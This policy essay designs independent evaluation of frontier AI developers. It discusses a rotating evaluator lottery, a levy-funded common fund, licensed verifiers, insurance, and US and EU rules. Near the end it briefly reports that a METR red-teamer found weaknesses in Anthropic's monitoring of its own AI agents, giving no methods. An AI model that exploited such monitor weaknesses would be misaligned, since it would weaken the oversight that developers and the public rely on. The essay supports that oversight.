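Donors could fund independent evaluations, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small. They propose requiring evaluators to rotate between developers after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must.

A cooling-off period limits a different reward, the job an assessor might get later. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in both directions between developers and auditors. This would shrink the pool of assessors, since the people who best understand developers' training systems have often just left a developer. A developer could argue that recent employees bring useful knowledge, much of which would be obsolete after a two-year wait. A reasonable compromise is to bar recent employees from leading an assessment or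 grading results, but let them explain the systems to the team.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can create a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses as its template the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. By the same logic, an evaluator shouldn't sell advice on fixing the problems it finds. That rule would exclude Goodfire from assessing the models it helps OpenAI correct. It would also raise questions about Accenture, which announced an evaluation practice with Anthropic on the day of the Forum's letter, because the consulting firm also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models.

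### The board that never assigned credit ratings

The United States nearly took the choice of rating agency away from issuers after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. The amendment would have created a board to assign a rating agency to each new structured security, such as one backed by a bundle of mortgages. The Securities and Exchange Commission would have overseen the board, and investors' representatives would have held a majority of its seats. The board could have used a lottery, a rotation or a formula that gave more work to accurate agencies. Issuers would still have paid for the assigned rating and could have bought others, but they couldn't have avoided the assigned one.

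House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study. The final Act required the SEC to examine the idea and then set up the system unless another arrangement would serve the public better. Critics told the SEC that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that a board would struggle to judge which agencies were accurate. In December 2012 the SEC's staff recommended a public discussion instead of a particular system. The commission held the discussion in May 2013 and never created the board.

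The idea failed without a trial, so its history is better evidence of how hard it is to pass than of whether it works. Guaranteed work is a real danger, and Lucas made a similar point about agencies that lacked skill. But a board that assigned AI evaluators could judge them without waiting years for defaults. It could order repeat tests and assign less work to evaluators that did badly.

### A common fund

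Under assignment alone, the developer still pays the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would help start it.

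A voluntary fund lasts only as long as its contributors want it to. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, about $22 million a year. The trust holds the members' contracts, and Meta can't dismiss a member. But the board can't continue unless Meta adds more money, so its members have a reason to care whether Meta still wants a board.

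A compulsory fee can reduce an evaluator's financial dependence on the developer. American public companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and face legal action if they refuse. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Some dependence remains, because Congress renews the drug fees every five years after the agency negotiates with the industry. A legislature could weaken a fund for AI evaluation in the same way, so the rate should be difficult to renegotiate after an unfavorable report.

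Kalkar and colleagues propose that one body approve evaluators and a separate administrator assign and pay them. Evaluators would submit plans before each assessment, and payment would depend on completing the agreed work. They wouldn't earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults. A developer could object that an assigned evaluator had a conflict or lacked the skills, but couldn't choose a replacement. The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

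The fund itself could favour a particular school of thought about AI risk, and every evaluator would then need its approval. Fixed terms for the people who assign work, published rules and a rota would limit this. (Two of the four people who wrote the proposal work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that might apply to such a fund.)

### Testing by governments

A government can select the evaluator, fund the evaluation from taxes and publish the results without the developer's consent, although it may still need that consent to access an unreleased model. It can also keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets.

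But governments often lack the people and equipment to evaluate models. The British government's institute, UK AISI, summarises a French paper on what evaluators should prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the body that licenses evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and public salary caps. A state's own testers would presumably face the same pressures. A state may also want its own industry to look safe, or a foreign rival's to look dangerous.

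Hiring private evaluators helps with staffing but can reintroduce the conflict of interest. The American AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a private company, in 2025. According to Scale's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could volunteer for tests and decide whether to share their results with the government. Scale, which stood to benefit from outsourcing, also argued that in-house government testing would be costly and slow. Later that year Meta, an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale. A government can avoid these problems by barring developers from owning its contractors and by receiving every result itself.

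### Licensed verification organisations

Many legislators prefer a middle course, in which the state licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against required safety outcomes. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, compares it to crash-testing a product rather than auditing whether a laboratory kept its commitments. The model appeals to legislators because private verifiers can hire specialists and update their methods faster than an agency can rewrite its rules.

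An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares these bodies with the outside institutions that check aircraft, drug trials and company accounts. The aircraft comparison also shows a danger, because the Federal Aviation Administration had formal authority over the 737 MAX and still didn't learn what Boeing's staff knew.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under most current proposals, the developer selects and pays its verifier, so verifiers could compete by being lenient. This is probably the most serious flaw in those proposals. Rating agencies and New York's garages favoured their customers even though the agencies were officially recognised and the garages were licensed by the state.

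A licence gives a verifier more to lose. If losing it would cost $50 million and a lenient report would bring in $2 million, an honest report is the better financial choice whenever the chance of exposure is above 4%. But if nobody inspects the verifier's work, the chance may well be lower. Licensing therefore works properly only if someone repeats the verifier's tests. A licensed verifier could also be assigned to a developer rather than chosen by it, which would remove much of the temptation to be lenient.

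### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers recommends compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that charges a dangerous developer too little bears the loss, so it has a financial reason to send competent inspectors and accept unfavorable findings. The developer still pays, but the insurer selects the evaluator and wants an accurate result.

Insurers may not yet know how to provide an independent evaluation. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' defences. Several insurers have asked for permission to limit their cover for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May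 Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

A legal duty to show insurers the relevant records would help with this. It wouldn't help with disasters larger than the insurer can pay for. Suppose an insurer would owe at most $1 billion, and there's a 1% chance of an accident that costs the public $50 billion. An inspection costs $20 million and would halve that chance:

| | Expected loss without inspection | Expected loss with inspection | Saving |
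|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Public, including the insurer | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |

The inspection is worth far more than it costs, but the insurer would lose $15 million by ordering it. A state fund could cover losses above $1 billion and charge developers according to their risk, but the state would then have to measure the risk itself. Insurance looks more useful for frequent, moderate harms, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, because insurers can learn from claims.

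It also does little to inform the public. An insurer's inspection could lead to a higher premium and a private letter without outsiders learning why. Even a blog post from the Institute for Law and AI, written by someone who works for an AI insurer, leaves open whether insurers will reduce harm or just protect their customers from lawsuits.

### What the rules require

Lawmakers have begun to require outside evaluation or to regulate outside evaluators, but all five main texts leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

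| Rule | Status | What it requires | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Sets up a state designation for verification organisations, but obliges no developer to use one | The developer, if it wants an evaluation |
| California's AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | The company that wants an audit |
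| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | A yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028 | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Binding only through a company's signature | Qualified, independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | The developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The developer |

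Kalkar and colleagues explain that an organisation seeking designation under SB 813 must show California's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 had failed, but its account predates the law's enactment. AB 1405 adds a public register. Both could help a company find a competent evaluator, or help a regulator identify whom to question after a bad audit, but neither requires a developer to have its models evaluated.

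Illinois has the firmest requirement, which is that a large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock, Williams et al., 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Since the developer hires the auditor, financial independence presumably rules out ownership and other business between them but allows a fee for the audit. The audit checks compliance with the law's requirements, so an auditor could approve a developer that faithfully follows a weak safety framework.

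The EU Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose AI show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. A signatory may skip this for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. While expertise is scarce, the second exception could apply so often that the requirement has little effect. It could also reward a half-hearted search. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* comes from a workshop on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, so a public body chooses the evaluators in the cases it takes up.

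OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, according to NPR. The companies promised to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, but the accord includes no government regulation. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of the existing system, in which companies choose and pay for their own evaluations.

Two other American measures would tighten the licensing of verifiers but still let developers choose among them. Connecticut's pilot programme lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, and a company that passes verification gets evidence it can use in court. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. AI Frontiers says the developer would hire the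 verifier.

### Four developers and six evaluators

Gujarat's reform combined random assignment of auditors, a flat fee paid from a central pool and surprise repeat readings, and it cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Those parts could be adapted to AI evaluation as follows.

Suppose four developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, and a law charges them a levy of 0.1%:

$$0.001 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$100\text{ million a year}$$

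The hypothetical developer with $60 billion in revenue would pay $60 million of this, less than it would lose from a four-day delay.

That is a lot of money for this field. METR announced about $17 million in donations through one large philanthropic programme in 2024, and the levy would raise almost six times that amount every year. The British government gave the taskforce that became UK AISI £100 million at its start in 2023. Neither the METR nor the taskforce figure is a current annual budget.

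Each January, the fund draws lots among six approved evaluators. Four each lead the assessment of one developer for the year, and the other two check their work. All six receive the same $12.5 million fee, regardless of their role or findings.

| Use of the levy | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Six evaluators at $12.5 million each, including computing | $75 million |
| Training and grants for new evaluators | $10 million |
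| Reserve for incidents and disputed results | $10 million |
| Administration, security and public reports | $5 million |
| Total | $100 million |

Leading laboratories each release a model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. At that rate, four developers would release about 24 a year, and each lead would assess six. After the leads submit all their results for the year, the fund randomly picks six of the 24 assessments for the checkers to repeat. Yearly checks would find errors too late for some launches, so the fund could draw part of the sample every few months. The checkers also regrade a fifth of the recorded runs from all 24 assessments.

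An evaluator that leads at one developer this year has a one-in-six chance of leading there next year, however harsh its report, so a lenient report would not improve its chance of returning. A lead that skewed one assessment would face a 25% chance of a repeat test. If it skewed all six, the chance that the checkers repeated at least one would be about 86%.

A repeat test won't always expose the shading, though. On the invented test with 100 tasks, luck gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, so two honest scores would differ with a standard deviation of about 7:

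$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$$

A lead that biased its score by 5 points could easily attribute the difference to chance. The researchers in Gujarat could average over hundreds of plants, but here each lead would have only one or two repeated assessments a year, so an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would mostly reward luck. Regrading is more precise because both graders look at the same runs. It can catch a lenient grader but not a lead that put too little effort into elicitation, so the design needs both regrading and repeated assessments.

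The law would also have to settle access and publication. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator with binding powers to resolve disputes over access. If information is still missing, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding records. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and each report would state whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

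### Where expertise and secrecy strain the design

The fund could have enough money but too few experts. Suppose each evaluator needs 15 specialists, or 90 altogether, and 120 suitable people work outside the developers. If a third of them left a developer within the past two years, a two-year cooling-off period would leave only 80. The fund could shorten the period, accept less experienced people or assess fewer models, but each choice would weaken something the design is meant to protect.

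Specialised tests make the shortage worse. If only two of the six evaluators have biologists who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, one must run the test and the other must repeat it. The lottery then decides only which of them goes first, and a conflict of interest at either would leave nobody to repeat the test. Evaluators could form joint teams or share specialists, which would ease the shortage but make the evaluator repeating a test less independent of the one that first ran it. Government laboratories might be better able to run these tests, since they already employ people with security clearances.

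Secrecy also limits the lottery. A lead sees a developer's unreleased models and perhaps its training code, and would have a one-in-two chance of leading the evaluation of a rival the next year. If developers insisted on a one-year gap before a lead could work at a competitor, the four leads could only return to the same developer or become checkers. The two former checkers could fill only two of the four lead places, so at least two leads would have to stay where they were, which would bring back the long relationships the lottery was supposed to prevent. Eight evaluators would be enough to replace all four leads every year, if the field could supply that many.

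Controls on information could make a shorter gap acceptable. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators on site, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take out of the building. They also want assessments to run continuously, so that evaluators can follow changes and test whether fixes work. For this reason, the design assigns a lead for a year rather than for a single release. There is some evidence that a few evaluators can be enough to find problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR identified several previously unknown weaknesses.

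Evaluators also need to keep their tasks private. If a lead runs its tasks on a developer's computers, the developer might record them and train the next model to pass them. The checkers' repeat test would then measure how well the model had been prepared for those tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly. The fund could hold back a fresh set of tasks for the repeats, but writing them would take up the time of the same scarce experts, and a lower score might only mean that the new tasks were harder.

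Random assignment also can't correct a bias that all six evaluators share. Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers' employees often have the same friends and similar ideas about which risks matter. If all six evaluators overlooked the same danger, the checkers would confirm the leads' results. The fund could reserve some places for evaluators from other fields, such as hospital safety or banking, though these evaluators would need time to learn how AI systems work.
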